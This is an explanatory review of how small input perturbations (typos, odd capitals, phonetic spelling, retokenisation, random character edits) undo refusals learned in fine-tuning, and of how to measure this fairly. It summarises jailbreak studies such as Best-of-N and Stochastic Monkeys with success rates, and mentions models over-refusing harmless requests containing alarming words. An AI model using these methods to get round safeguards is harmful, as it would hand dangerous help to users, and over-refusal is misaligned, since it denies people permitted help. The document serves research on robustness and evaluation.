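# Why small input perturbations undo behaviour added by fine-tuning

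## What fine-tuning adds and how its robustness is measured

Fine-tuning is the later part of a language model's training, in which developers turn a general text predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples and feedback until it follows instructions, responds in a given style and declines requests for harmful help. Most of the examples are clean input, meaning text with standard spelling, grammar and formatting. But *Latent Undertow* (David, Fomin and LeVi, 2026) cites an estimate that over 40% of what users send to language models contains typing errors or faulty grammar.

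Small changes to the input can undo behaviour added by fine-tuning. A model that refuses a harmful request in clean spelling may comply when the request contains a few typos, uses informal spelling or is split into tokens in an unusual way. Sometimes its answer shows that it still understood what the user wanted. One possible explanation is that fine-tuned behaviour holds only on clean, familiar input, while abilities from earlier training work on a wider range of input. Other causes could produce the same failures, and careless measurement can make a model appear to fail when it hasn't.

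### How a model learns to refuse

Before a language model processes text, a program called a tokeniser splits it into tokens, which are often words or parts of words. A common word is usually one token, and a rare string becomes several. In an example from *TokSuite* (2025), a comparison of tokenisers, one tokeniser keeps "doctor" whole but splits the misspelling "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". A typo that a human reader barely notices therefore changes the sequence of tokens the model receives.

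Pretraining produces a base model, which has learned to predict the next token across a very large body of text. Given a harmful request, a base model continues the text in some plausible way, which may be an answer, a list of similar questions or a refusal. Developers then apply supervised fine-tuning, in which they train the model on prompts paired with the replies they want, making those replies more probable. For a harmful request, the wanted reply is a refusal.

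Preference training comes next and uses pairs of replies to the same prompt, one marked as better. *How I Aligned Your Model* (2026) describes a typical method for training refusals. The model generates several answers to each harmful prompt. When these include both a natural refusal and an unsafe answer, the refusal becomes the "chosen" reply and the unsafe answer the "rejected" one. Training then makes the chosen reply more probable relative to the rejected one. Many developers finish with reinforcement learning, which rewards replies that score well.

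*Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an openly documented model family, covers all of these stages. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reuses the Olmo 3 recipe, reports 2.1 million examples for supervised fine-tuning and 150,000 pairs for preference training. CoCoNot, one of the safety datasets, supplies about 11,000 of those examples and 2,200 of the pairs.

The developers released the model's intermediate versions, so the effect of each training stage on refusal can be measured. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) tests the 7-billion-parameter model on SORRY-Bench, a set of requests that a model should refuse. The base model gave unsafe answers to 39.0% of requests, and supervised fine-tuning for the instruction-following version reduced this to 3.0%. Preference training raised the rate somewhat, and it was 3.9% after reinforcement learning. The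 model avoided unsafe answers on 97% of requests after supervised fine-tuning, but fine-tuning added only about 36 percentage points of that, because the base model already avoided them on 61%. A perturbation that raised the unsafe-answer rate from 3% to 10% would therefore reverse about a fifth of what fine-tuning added.

The training stages are becoming less distinct, and a base model may already have had safety training. *Safety Mid-Training* (2026) reports that adding safety data before fine-tuning makes the base model itself safer, and that the gain remains after fine-tuning on general data alone.

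### Which changes count as small

A small perturbation changes the form of an input, but a human reader can still work out its meaning. The table shows the main kinds applied to one harmless sentence, "please call the doctor tonight".

| Perturbation | What changes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Typo | A neighbouring key, or swapped letters | please call the doctpr tonight |
| Case change | Capitals in odd places | pleaSe call the DOctor tonight |
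| Missing characters | Dropped letters, spaces or punctuation | plese callthe doctor tonight |
| Phonetic spelling | Spelling by sound | pleez kall the dokter tonite |
| Dialect | Words, particles or grammar of another variety | please call the doctor tonight lah |
| Code-mixing | Two languages in one script | please aaj raat doctor ko call karo |
| Retokenisation | Only the split into tokens | "doctor" enters as "doc" + "tor" |

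Unlike the other perturbations, retokenisation leaves the text unchanged and alters only how it is split into tokens. A tokeniser normally splits a given text in one way, called the canonical tokenisation, but the vocabulary usually allows others. *Emergent retokenization symmetry in large language models* (2026) describes experiments that use typos as a separate baseline alongside retokenised prompts. The distinction is useful because a typo changes the letters and often the split as well.

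Robustness tests need to check that their perturbations preserve meaning. In *Brittlebench*, Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026) required that the correct answer stay the same and that no information needed for it be lost. A language model checked samples of every perturbation type, and three expert annotators checked the riskiest types; 99.8% of the judged cases passed. David and colleagues also distinguish changes that preserve the user's intent from changes that preserve the model's behaviour. In their typo tests on three models, the model took the altered prompt as the same request in 94.6% of pairs, but gave an equivalent response in only 76.6%. The failures of interest are those where the model recognises the same request but responds differently.

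The amount of perturbation also matters. In *When Noise Fabricates Bias*, Ryu, Lee and colleagues (2026) treat typos in about 30% of words as closest to real user text, and typos in every word as an upper bound.

Many jailbreaks, which are inputs designed to get past a model's refusals, change far more than the form of a request. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) compares eight attacks, including fictional scenarios, persuasion and long runs of example dialogues. If a model gives way after an argument is added, the argument may be the reason, so the failure is little evidence about the effect of form. Studies sometimes change both form and content. *Phonetic Perturbations Reveal Tokenizer-Rooted Safety Gaps in LLMs* (Aswal and Jaiswal, 2025) recasts requests as hypothetical scenarios, then mixes in Hindi, then respells sensitive words by sound, so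 only the last step isolates the effect of spelling. Later retraining is a separate case because it alters the model rather than the input.

### Comparing lost behaviour with lost understanding

Let b(x) score the trained behaviour on input x, with 1 for a refusal and 0 for anything else, and let T be a perturbation. Then

behaviour loss = average over x of [ b(x) − b(T(x)) ]

A loss of 0.25 means that the refusal rate fell by 25 percentage points. This number is almost impossible to interpret on its own, because the same typos may also have damaged the model's understanding of the request. Interpreting it also requires the same average, computed under the same T, with b replaced by a score for understanding or task accuracy.

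An average can also understate how many decisions changed, because flips in opposite directions cancel out. Among 294 pairs of harmful prompts, David and colleagues counted 27 in which typos flipped the model between refusing and complying, 15 towards compliance and 12 towards refusal. The behaviour loss is therefore 3 in 294, or about one percentage point, although 9% of the decisions changed. If the model samples its replies at random, some flips would occur without typos, so a careful study either removes the randomness or repeats the clean prompt as a control.

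The choice of partner task can decide the outcome. In *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025), the Qwen models' performance on a simple inference task hardly changed at a 10% typo rate, while their accuracy on multi-step maths problems fell from around 40 on clean text to around 27 at a 70% typo rate. Someone who used the maths score to measure understanding could miss a weakness specific to refusal, while someone who used the inference task could mistake a general loss of understanding for such a weakness.

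Two designs come closer to a fair comparison. Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, applied the same alterations to harmless exam questions, and also gave altered harmful requests to a model whose safety training had been removed. Neither test leaves anything for refusal to do, so any drop in quality comes from damaged ability. Nikolić, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *The Jailbreak Tax*, fine-tuned models to refuse maths questions, which they then did about 95% of the time. Here one question tests both things, because a non-refusal either contains the right number or does not. They define the tax as

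(accuracy before refusal training − accuracy of the jailbroken answers) / accuracy before refusal training

Some attacks barely reduce accuracy on this measure, and one removes up to 92% of it. Those attacks change much more than spelling, so the results do not carry over to typos, but the same experimental design would work for testing them.

### Refusals, compliant answers and garbled ones

The refusal rate is the share of harmful requests that the model declines. The attack success rate is the share that receive a compliant answer, and it can be interpreted only if the number of attempts and the judge are stated. The two rates may not add up to 100%, because a reply can also be off-topic or gibberish.

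Repeated attempts can greatly raise a measured success rate. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, the chance of at least one success in K attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^K. *Comparison requires valid measurement* (Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues, 2026) applies this formula to a published comparison that allowed one method 392 responses per request and its rival only one. At p = 0.01, 392 attempts have a 98% chance of producing at least one success. The paper also reports a test in which Llama 2 7B Chat received unaltered requests 50 times each, at a very random setting, and at least one attempt succeeded for 83% of the requests. A method that tries many random typos therefore needs a control that repeats the clean prompt equally often, to separate the effect of the typos from that of repeated attempts.

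Aswal and Jaiswal also measure response relevance, the share of non-refusals that address the original request. This helps identify when a model has stopped refusing because it no longer understands the request. However, the set of non-refusals changes with the perturbation, and a model that refuses nearly everything on clean input leaves few replies for comparison.

Why not count a garbled reply as a bypass? It gives the user nothing, and it does not show that the model recognised the request and went along with it. Souly and colleagues re-examined a reported 43% success rate against GPT-4 from translating requests into Scots Gaelic, and found the outputs generally vacuous or incoherent. Their own score is

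(1 − refused) × (specific + convincing) / 2

with "refused" either 0 or 1 and both ratings rescaled to run from 0 to 1. A refusal scores zero, and so does an answer with no specific or convincing content. For judging danger this is sensible. For judging whether a trained disposition held, it is slightly off, because a model that willingly gives a poor answer has still failed to refuse. The human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) fit that purpose better: they run from outright refusal to full compliance on a five-level scale and ignore whether the content would work.

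The next two tables use invented numbers. Each imagines 100 harmful requests and 100 harmless questions, clean and then with the same typos. In this one, refusal falls while comprehension holds:

| | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the harmful request | 95 | 70 |
| Complies, on topic | 3 | 27 |
| Garbled or off-topic | 2 | 3 |
| Answers the harmless question correctly | 92 | 90 |

In this one, both fall:

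| | Clean | Perturbed |
|---|---|---|
| Refuses the harmful request | 95 | 70 |
| Complies, on topic | 3 | 6 |
| Garbled or off-topic | 2 | 24 |
| Answers the harmless question correctly | 92 | 64 |

The behaviour loss is 25 points in both cases. In the case where comprehension dropped by only 2 points, the model's comprehension was mostly intact but it complied anyway, so refusal was more fragile than understanding. This fits the hypothesis but does not settle the cause. The 28-point drop in the other case shows that the typos disrupted comprehension as well as refusal, so it is not evidence of a special weakness in fine-tuning. The rise from 3 to 6 compliant answers could easily be chance. A judge that only looked for refusal phrases would report the same rise in attack success rate, from 5% to 30%, in both cases.

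### How automated judges err

Studies with thousands of replies rarely have people grade them all. The cheapest alternative is to search the replies for stock refusal phrases. Nguyen and colleagues measured a 96.0% success rate for translation attacks this way, but only 2.7% when a language model scored the replies using a rubric. They also reviewed 50 final replies from one model and found that 31 only translated the request back into English.

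Better judges still make mistakes, and the mistakes need not cancel out. If α is the true success rate, Chouldechova and colleagues show that the expected measured rate, for one attempt per request, is

TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

where TPR is the share of real successes that the judge catches and FPR is the share of failures that it wrongly counts. In their example two systems both have a true rate of 50% and the judge is 80% accurate on each, yet the measured rates come out at 60% and 46%.

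The same arithmetic can create a false typo effect. Suppose a model complies with 5% of requests, whether clean or misspelled, and the judge correctly flags 90% of the compliant replies. The judge also wrongly flags 5% of the other replies on clean prompts and 25% on misspelled prompts, where the replies are messier. The measured compliance rate is then about 9% on clean prompts and about 28% on misspelled ones, although the true rate is 5% on both.

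Published estimates of the judges' accuracy conflict. Mu (2026), in *An Empirical Measurement of Jailbreaking Evaluators*, compared six judges with human labels and found that the best reached 92.3% accuracy with a false positive rate of 5.8%. *A Coin Flip for Safety*, based on 6,642 human-labelled replies, found that judges performed near chance. The HarmBench classifier, which appears in both studies, scored 88.3% in Mu's main test but as little as 45% on one model's replies to unaltered harmful prompts in the other study. Selection probably explains much of the gap. In the near-chance study, humans labelled only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful, which removed the easy refusals and left the deceptive cases. Its figures are therefore a poor guide to accuracy over all replies, but they are a reason for caution about methods that search through thousands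 of replies for one that a judge will flag. In one of the study's comparisons, Best-of-N, an attack that combines random character changes with as many as 10,000 attempts, had the highest success rate before correction for false positives and the lowest afterward.

Noise can also affect the judge directly. Ryu and colleagues asked four models to judge social bias in replies, then added typos to about 30% of the words in those replies. Between 1.2% and 10.7% of verdicts changed, depending on the judge. In the most fragile judge, 240 verdicts changed from neutral to biased and 2 changed from biased to neutral. The researchers did not test verdicts about harm, but a one-sided error of that kind would bias any comparison of clean with misspelled text. A simple partial remedy is to give the judge the plain English version of each request, whatever spelling the tested model received, as Aswal and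 Jaiswal did when their judge scored relevance.

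## Four explanations and what each predicts

If typos lower a model's refusal rate but leave its comprehension intact, there are four possible explanations. Safety training may have covered too narrow a range of text. Refusal may depend on particular words. Fine-tuning may add only a thin layer of behaviour over the base model. Or noise may disturb every behaviour, and refusal may tolerate less of it. All four can be true at once, but they make different predictions.

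### Coverage: safety training on mostly clean text

Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt (2023), in *Jailbroken*, proposed an explanation they called mismatched generalisation. Pretraining uses a larger and more varied body of text than safety training, so a model gains abilities that safety training does not cover. When a request relies on one of these abilities, the model can follow it but has not been trained to refuse requests in that form. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) restates this idea as overfitting, in which the model learns the patterns of its training examples too closely because safety data is limited.

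Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude v1.3, leading models of early 2023, on 32 harmful requests. When both the request and the reply used a text encoding, GPT-4 complied with 34% of the requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo complied with 3%, and 91% of its outcomes were unclear, which the researchers attributed to its inability to understand complex inputs. They argued that scale alone would not remove the vulnerability, because greater ability had created it. They had no access to the companies' training data and called their confirmation indirect.

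An encoding is a much bigger change than a typo. The closest these tests came to a small perturbation was replacing letters with similar-looking digits and symbols. GPT-4 complied with 3 of the 32 requests altered this way, compared with 1 of the 32 unaltered requests, and Claude v1.3 refused all 32 in both cases. We can therefore learn little about typos from the original evidence for mismatched generalisation.

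Geh, Shao and Van den Broeck (2025), in *Adversarial Tokenization*, apply similar reasoning to token splits. Safety training makes harmful replies less likely, but it uses the canonical tokenisation of each request, v*. It therefore raises p(refusal | v*) directly, while for another split v of the same text, p(refusal | v) rises only as far as the learning carries over to v. They offer this as an intuition, and their tests found more compliance on some unusual splits.

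Retokenisation is also a problem for the coverage account. Geh and colleagues point out that models train on only one split of each text, yet they understand the others. That understanding can't come from having seen such input. Instruction-following raises a similar problem, because developers strengthen it through fine-tuning, yet GPT-4 followed encoded instructions. A more defensible version is that broad training generalises further than narrow training, even to kinds of input that neither included.

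### Surface cues: refusal tied to particular words

A model could learn to refuse requests that contain words like "bomb" instead of learning to refuse requests for harm. A typo in the word would then remove the cue for refusing.

Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, created such cues on purpose. They fine-tuned a base model, Llama 3.1 8B, on 1,024 general examples and 256 harmful requests, each paired with an explanation of why the request was harmful. In five versions of the data, a stock refusal sentence came before the explanation only if the request contained that version's chosen word: "drug", "kill", "money", "steal" or "shoot". Each version had about 51 such examples. They then tested the models on 50 harmless questions containing each word. The model trained without any refusal sentences answered 88% of the "shoot" questions. The "shoot" version answered 72%, while the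 other four still answered 88% or 90%. The effect was less specific for "money". Compliance fell from 60% to 36% in the "money" version, but also to 42% in all the others.

A single word can also raise or lower refusal in finished models. Zhang, Zandsalimy and Sushmita (2026) tested eight models in *Which Words a Model Fears*. They added one unrelated word associated with harm to harmful prompts that all eight had answered, and refusal rose by 10 to 49 percentage points, depending on the model. They also replaced one word with a synonym in harmless prompts that a model refused, which lowered refusal by 3 to 28 points. Replacing a word they had identified as inert changed refusal by at most 2 points.

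Harmless wording can also act as a cue. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) removed the harmful part of each harmful training request, leaving a harmless remainder. A Llama 3 model without its usual safety training refused 3.6% of these remainders before fine-tuning on a mixture of refusals and ordinary answers, and 71% afterwards. Refusal dropped to 45% on the paraphrases furthest from the original wording, although those paraphrases had also lost some of the content. Both the surface-cue and coverage accounts fit this result, since refusal weakens as the input moves away from the training examples.

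Most of this evidence comes from harmless requests that models refuse by mistake. *Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (2026) separately varied whether requests were harmful and whether they contained alarming words. One model refused 100% of harmful requests without the alarming words. In another, removing those words lowered the refusal rate from 66% to 59%. The effect on harmless requests was much larger in the first model, which refused 59% of those with alarming words and 8% of those without. Trigger words may therefore explain over-refusal better than they explain compliance with misspelled harmful requests.

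### A thin change over the base model

*LIMA* (2023) introduced the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that fine-tuning teaches it which format to use with users. If so, a small set of fine-tuning examples should be enough, and *LIMA* used 1,000. Kim and Kim's results fit this. After training on their 1,280 examples, in which every safety reply included a refusal sentence, Llama 3.1 8B complied with only 2% of the requests in AdvBench, a standard set of harmful prompts.

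The "wrapper" claim is more specific about what happens inside the model. In *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks*, Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pretrained small models to count letters in a string, mostly "a", and then fine-tuned them to count "b". In some of the fine-tuning data, "b" always occurred exactly once more than "a", so a model could count "a" and add one. Models that had rarely counted "b" in pretraining learned this shortcut and failed when the pattern was absent. Removing 5 to 15 neurons brought back their ability to count "a". The researchers called the small added transformation a wrapper. This wrapper relied on a coincidence in the training data, so the experiment also links thin changes to surface cues.

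They found a similar result in models that write simple stories. After fine-tuning to avoid plot twists, one model still put twists in 12% of its stories. Thirty steps of retraining raised this to 56%. A model that had never seen twists in pretraining also started at 12%, but reached only 31% after the same retraining. The first model recovered faster because its ability to write twists had survived the fine-tuning that seemed to delete it. These models were very small, and in the counting experiments a higher learning rate sometimes changed the underlying computation more.

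*Extracting and Understanding the Superficial Knowledge in Alignment* (Chen, Perin and colleagues, 2025) tests how much of real safety training is this shallow. The researchers froze everything in Llama 2 base models except the final linear layer, which turns the internal state into scores for the next token, and trained that layer to imitate the chat version. The 7-billion-parameter base model gave unsafe replies to 66% of harmful requests, while the chat version and the altered base model gave none. On average, the same change recovered only 58% of the chat models' gain in maths and 78% of their gain in truthfulness. The researchers conclude that alignment is not entirely superficial. A final layer can only use information that is already in the internal state, so the safety result means the base model must already have represented something that separates harmful requests from others.

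Critics have mostly attacked the broader hypothesis. Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024), in *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, found that performance in maths, coding and other areas kept improving with more fine-tuning examples, following a power law. Fine-tuning also helped models use new knowledge. They called the hypothesis "at best, an over-simplification". Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, tried to settle what it means. They define the complexity of a task T, at performance δ and given a model's weights θ, as

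C(T_δ | θ) = min { length of P : score of P, with access to θ, ≥ δ }

where P is a program that adapts the model, including any training data or new weights it needs. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes were enough for strong performance. The tasks were maths, translation and instruction-following, so the result does not directly concern refusal.

A small change is not necessarily fragile. The score in this definition is an average over a chosen set of inputs. If those inputs are all clean, one short program can score well and still fail on typos, while another might work on both. Pruning neurons or retraining a model shows how easily someone can remove a behaviour by altering the model, but not whether altering the input would remove it.

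Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, studied a synthetic task and ran supporting checks on Llama models. They found that safety fine-tuning made small weight changes that acted mainly on unsafe inputs and separated them from safe ones inside the model. Jailbreak inputs produced internal activity closer to that of safe inputs, so the changes had little effect on them. One type of jailbreak used instructions that were absent from the safety data but equivalent to ones in it, which is a small-scale example of the coverage account. These results don't establish whether a typo shifts a request far enough to have the same effect. How deep the changes from fine-tuning go is also unsettled. Abbas, Petrova and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal*, note that other researchers have found deeper changes.

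### The null account: noise and a narrow margin

A model may refuse a prompt on one run and comply on another, even when the prompt is unchanged. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, gave 876 harmful prompts to four models, 20 times each, under different random seeds and temperatures (temperature sets how random the sampling is). Responses were labelled as refusal, partial answer or compliance, and between 18% and 28% of prompts, depending on the model, received more than one label. Even at temperature 0, which should remove the randomness, labels changed for 5% to 12% of prompts. Some of that variation was noise in the judge's labelling.

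Typos also damage abilities that don't depend on fine-tuning. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* compares nine base models with their instruction-tuned versions and finds that typos lower the accuracy of both. The tuned versions did better on clean input but often lost as much accuracy as the base models, or more. This counts somewhat against a strict null account, although a model that starts with higher accuracy also has more accuracy to lose.

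Equal damage to refusal and comprehension can look like a special weakness in refusal, as an example with invented numbers shows. Each harmful request has a refusal score, and the model refuses when the score is above 0. The scores follow a normal distribution with mean 2 and standard deviation 1, so Φ(−2), or 2.3%, of requests get through, where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z. A perturbation that lowers every score by 1 raises this to Φ(−1), or 15.9%. Comprehension works the same way but its scores have a mean of 4, so after the same shift it fails in Φ(−3), or 0.13%, of cases.

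The last column of this table replaces the shift with random noise, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 and is independent of the original score.

| | Mean score | Failures on clean input | After a shift of −1 | After random noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | 2 | 2.3% | 15.9% | 7.9% |
| Comprehension | 4 | 0.003% | 0.13% | 0.23% |

Refusal would break down while comprehension held, even though the perturbation affected both scores equally. The noise has no preferred direction, but it makes failures more common because most requests start on the refusing side of the threshold. About 6.4% of requests flip from refusal to compliance, and 0.8% flip the other way. A majority of flips towards compliance is therefore weak evidence against the null account. David and colleagues found a nearly even split, 15 flips against 12, which looks more like the result of drawing a fresh reply to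 each prompt.

Real models have no single measured refusal score, and the distribution need not be normal. Still, the margin explanation fits some observations. Larsen's unstable prompts were concentrated in topics where it is unclear what counts as harmful. For 89% of copyright requests, fewer than 16 of the 20 replies agreed, but this was true of none of the 15 self-harm requests. *Investigating Neurons and Heads in Transformer-based LLMs for Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that in comprehension tests, larger models kept more of their accuracy as typos accumulated, as they would if they had wider margins.

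The other accounts can also be described in terms of a score and a threshold. If coverage is the problem, the perturbation lowers the refusal score more than the comprehension score. If refusal depends on surface cues, the refusal score falls sharply when a typo changes a cue word and barely moves otherwise. If the thin-change account is right, fine-tuning leaves the refusal score close to the threshold. If the null account is right, narrow margins result from difficulty, so a hard pretrained ability such as multi-step maths should be just as fragile.

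### Predictions that could separate the accounts

| Account | Does understanding survive? | Which way do decisions flip? | Do base models show the same loss? | Which remedy should work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coverage | Yes, where broader training supports it | Mostly from refusal to compliance | No, their abilities carry over to messy text | Safety examples with typos, dialect and unusual token splits |
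| Surface cues | Yes | Towards compliance when a cue disappears, towards refusal when one appears | No, because fine-tuning creates the link to refusal | Training on reasons, and on harmless requests with similar wording |
| Thin change | Yes | Towards what the base model would have done | No, the fragile layer is absent | Deeper changes to internal representations, or safety data in pretraining |
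| Null | Only where its margin is wider | Both ways, with the balance depending on the starting refusal rate | Yes, on abilities with similar margins | Less noise or wider margins for all behaviours |

The coverage and thin-change explanations make similar predictions in several columns, but the model's replies could help distinguish them. If a typo undoes all the fine-tuning, the model should behave like its base model. For Olmo 3, the rate of unsafe answers on SORRY-Bench would then be near the base model's 39%. If only the safety training fails to carry over to the altered input, the model can still follow instructions, so it should answer fluently as an assistant and the rate could go well above 39%.

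If refusals depend on surface cues, typos in alarming words should also reduce false refusals of harmless requests, and typos elsewhere in the sentence should matter much less. An experimenter could test the null account by comparing how the same typos affect a fine-tuned behaviour and a pretrained ability that are equally close to failing on clean input.

Remedies are a less decisive test. If training on misspelled harmful requests restores refusal, that supports the coverage account, but the same training could teach the model misspelled versions of its cue words or widen the margin. Kim and Kim's remedy has a similar ambiguity. When they trained Llama 3.1 8B on explanations without the stock refusal sentence, its compliance with harmless but alarming questions in one test set rose from 39% to 71%. Compliance with AdvBench requests stayed at 2%, though on another harmful set it rose from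 2% to 6%. But putting "Thank you for asking!" before every explanation brought compliance with the harmless questions back to 44%. Much of the problem therefore came from having a fixed opening, even one that contained no refusal.

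## Tests with random typos and character changes

Researchers can test how fragile refusal is by randomly altering harmful requests and counting how often the model stops refusing. The two best-known experiments found large effects, but both gave the model many altered copies of each request and counted the attack as successful if one or a few copies worked. Comparisons of one clean prompt with one misspelled prompt find much smaller effects, and similar noise also makes models worse at ordinary tasks.

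### Twenty-five altered copies of each request

*Stochastic Monkeys at Play* (Vega, Huang and colleagues, 2024) tested 17 models, nearly all of them small open models from 2023 and 2024, on 25 randomly altered copies of each of the 450 requests in SORRY-Bench. Some alterations replaced, inserted or deleted characters in the request, up to about 5% of its length. At 5%, more than a fifth of five-letter words contain a change. Other alterations added one random string before, after or inside the request, which left nearly all the words whole. The models used greedy decoding, which always picks the most probable next token, so the same prompt should always produce the same reply.

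Llama 3.1 8B complied with 14.0% of the unaltered requests and Qwen 2 7B with 46.7%. The most effective alteration raised the attack success rate by 11.6 percentage points in Llama 3.1 8B and by 21.6 in Qwen 2 7B. Three other safety-trained models, Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Phi 3 Small, had increases between those two figures.

Compliance rose by about as much in models without explicit safety training, by 11.1 points for Zephyr 7B, 20.0 for Vicuna 7B and 20.9 for Mistral 7B. These models do refuse some requests, though far fewer than safety-trained models do. Mistral 7B complied with 65.3% of the unaltered requests. The result is hard to reconcile with the coverage account, which attributes the effect to the narrowness of dedicated safety data, although these models' general chat data may have contained some refusals.

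GPT-4o, tested in November 2024, was more stable. It complied with 34.9% of the unaltered requests. Deleting characters raised this rate by 9.3 percentage points, and the other alterations raised it by between 2.7 and 5.3.

Changing characters in the request itself usually had a larger effect than adding random strings near it. For Llama 3 8B, the gain averaged 12.1 points across the three kinds of character edit, compared with 1.8 for added strings. For Phi 3 Small, the averages were 20.2 and 6.8. The gap was much smaller in Mistral 7B and Zephyr 7B, but Vicuna 7B's results were closer to those of the safety-trained models. Increasing the noise from 5% to 10% tended to raise the gains from character edits but hardly changed those from added strings. These results fit several explanations, because damaging a word can remove a cue for refusing, take the request outside the training data, or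 make the request harder to read.

A result on compressed models is more informative about margins. Vega and colleagues reduced the precision of Llama 3 8B's weights to 4 bits each. Compliance with unaltered requests rose by only 1.1 points, but the success rate with character edits rose by 14.9 points on average. Compression may have moved many refusals close enough to the threshold for character edits to push them over it. But Llama 2 7B barely changed, and the success rate for Qwen 2 7B fell, apparently because its replies had become worse.

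The researchers also tested PAIR, a much stronger attack in which a second language model repeatedly rewrites the content of the request. With 27 attempts per request, PAIR raised the success rate on Llama 2 7B by 84 percentage points, compared with 25 for the best random alteration under the same counting rule. But PAIR often made the request milder, so the answers could be less harmful.

### Plain resampling as a control

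An automated judge scored 25 replies per request, which gave it 25 chances to make a mistake. Vega and colleagues labelled 1,220 sets of replies by hand to estimate how often it wrongly flagged at least one reply in a set. Among sets in which no reply complied, this happened in 19.7% of those for prompts with replaced characters and 2.4% of those for unaltered prompts. The researchers therefore required at least three flagged replies out of 25 for replaced characters, and at least two for inserted or deleted ones. All the gains above use this stricter rule, except in the comparison with PAIR.

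Extra attempts can also raise the success rate without any typos. To measure this, the researchers turned on random sampling at temperature 1 and drew 25 replies to each unaltered prompt. The table shows the percentage of requests for which the judge flagged at least one reply. The columns for altered prompts average results across the three kinds of character edit.

| Model | Clean prompt, one greedy reply | 25 altered prompts, greedy replies | Clean prompt, 25 random replies | 25 altered prompts, random replies |
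|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 15 | 38 | 26 | 41 |
| Llama 3 8B | 24 | 46 | 45 | 55 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 14 | 28 | 34 | 28 |
| Phi 3 Small | 17 | 50 | 40 | 60 |
| Qwen 2 7B | 47 | 75 | 77 | 82 |
| Mistral 7B | 65 | 91 | 92 | 95 |
| Vicuna 7B | 41 | 69 | 87 | 78 |
| Zephyr 7B | 86 | 98 | 98 | 98 |

Asking the clean question 25 times worked about as well as asking 25 misspelled versions with greedy decoding for Llama 3 8B, and better for Llama 3.1 8B and Vicuna 7B.

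The fairest comparison is between the last two columns, where both conditions have 25 random replies and only the spelling differs. Character edits raised the success rate by 20 points for Phi 3 Small, 15 for Llama 2 7B and 10 for Llama 3 8B. They raised it by 4 points for two other models and made no difference for Zephyr 7B, which already refused almost no requests without them. The success rate was lower with edits for Llama 3.1 8B, by 6 points, and for Vicuna 7B, by 9 points.

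Even these figures may overstate the effect of typos, because the judge wrongly flagged more replies to misspelled prompts. Under the stricter rule, the average gain shrinks to about 4 points for Llama 2 7B and Phi 3 Small and disappears for the other models. But that comparison understates the effect, because the clean prompt still needs only one flagged reply. The real effect probably lies between the two estimates, so typos weakened refusal beyond what repetition did in some of these models but not in others.

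Vega and colleagues also did not put the same character edits into harmless questions, so their results don't show how much the edits reduced the model's comprehension. The judge compared each reply with the original request, so a correctly flagged reply does mean that the model had understood what the user wanted.

### How small chances add up

If each altered prompt independently has a 1% chance of getting a compliant answer, the chance that at least one of 25 succeeds is about 22% (1 − 0.99^25 ≈ 0.22). A model that refuses 99% of altered prompts therefore appears to fail on more than a fifth of requests when each request is tried 25 times.

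We can apply the same arithmetic in reverse to the Llama 2 7B figures. With greedy decoding, trying 25 altered prompts per request raised the success rate by 22.5 points when one flagged reply counted as success. The model had refused 85% of the clean requests, so the increase is about 26% of those refusals. If an altered prompt were equally likely to work on every refused request, a success rate of only 1.2% per prompt would produce this result. The true average must be higher if some requests were much easier than others, because extra successes on an easy request add nothing to the total. We therefore can't infer from a success rate over many attempts how often a single message with typos gets through.

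The attempts also have to differ from each other. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) describes a test in which each request had only one encoded version and the model ran at temperature 0 with a fixed seed. Its hundred attempts were nearly identical, differing only through small irregularities in the computation. The paper recommends reporting the number of distinct replies per request alongside the number of attempts.

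### Up to ten thousand attempts

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) took repetition much further, allowing up to 10,000 altered copies of each of 159 requests from HarmBench, another standard set of harmful requests. Each copy combined random capitals, scrambled letters and changed characters, which is heavier damage than most people's typing errors. The model replied at temperature 1, and the attack stopped at the first harmful answer. People reviewed every reply that the automated judge had flagged and counted relevant harmful information as a success even if it was incomplete.

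With 10,000 attempts, the attack succeeded on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% of requests to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Hughes, Price and colleagues (2025) give the same figures in the conference version of the paper and report that the attack also works on o1, an early reasoning model. All three models date from 2024.

Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with only one of the 159 clean requests (0.6%) when asked once. The researchers also repeated the clean requests 500 times. They reported these results mostly as ratios, so the approximate rates in the second column are calculated from those ratios.

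| Model | 500 clean attempts | 500 altered attempts | 10,000 altered attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | about 19% | 68% | 78% |
| GPT-4o | about 2.5% | 56% | 89% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | about 7% | 24% | 50% |

Repeating the prompt unchanged raised the success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet from 0.6% to about 19%. Altering the text clearly raised success rates further, most of all on GPT-4o, where it multiplied the rate by 22. These results are stronger evidence that the alterations have an effect than the results for the small models, possibly because the alterations were heavier. At temperature 0, where the same prompt gives almost the same reply each time, the attack's success rate fell by 0.7 points on Claude 3 Opus and 27.7 points on Gemini 1.5 Pro. Most of the variation between attempts must therefore come from the changes in the text.

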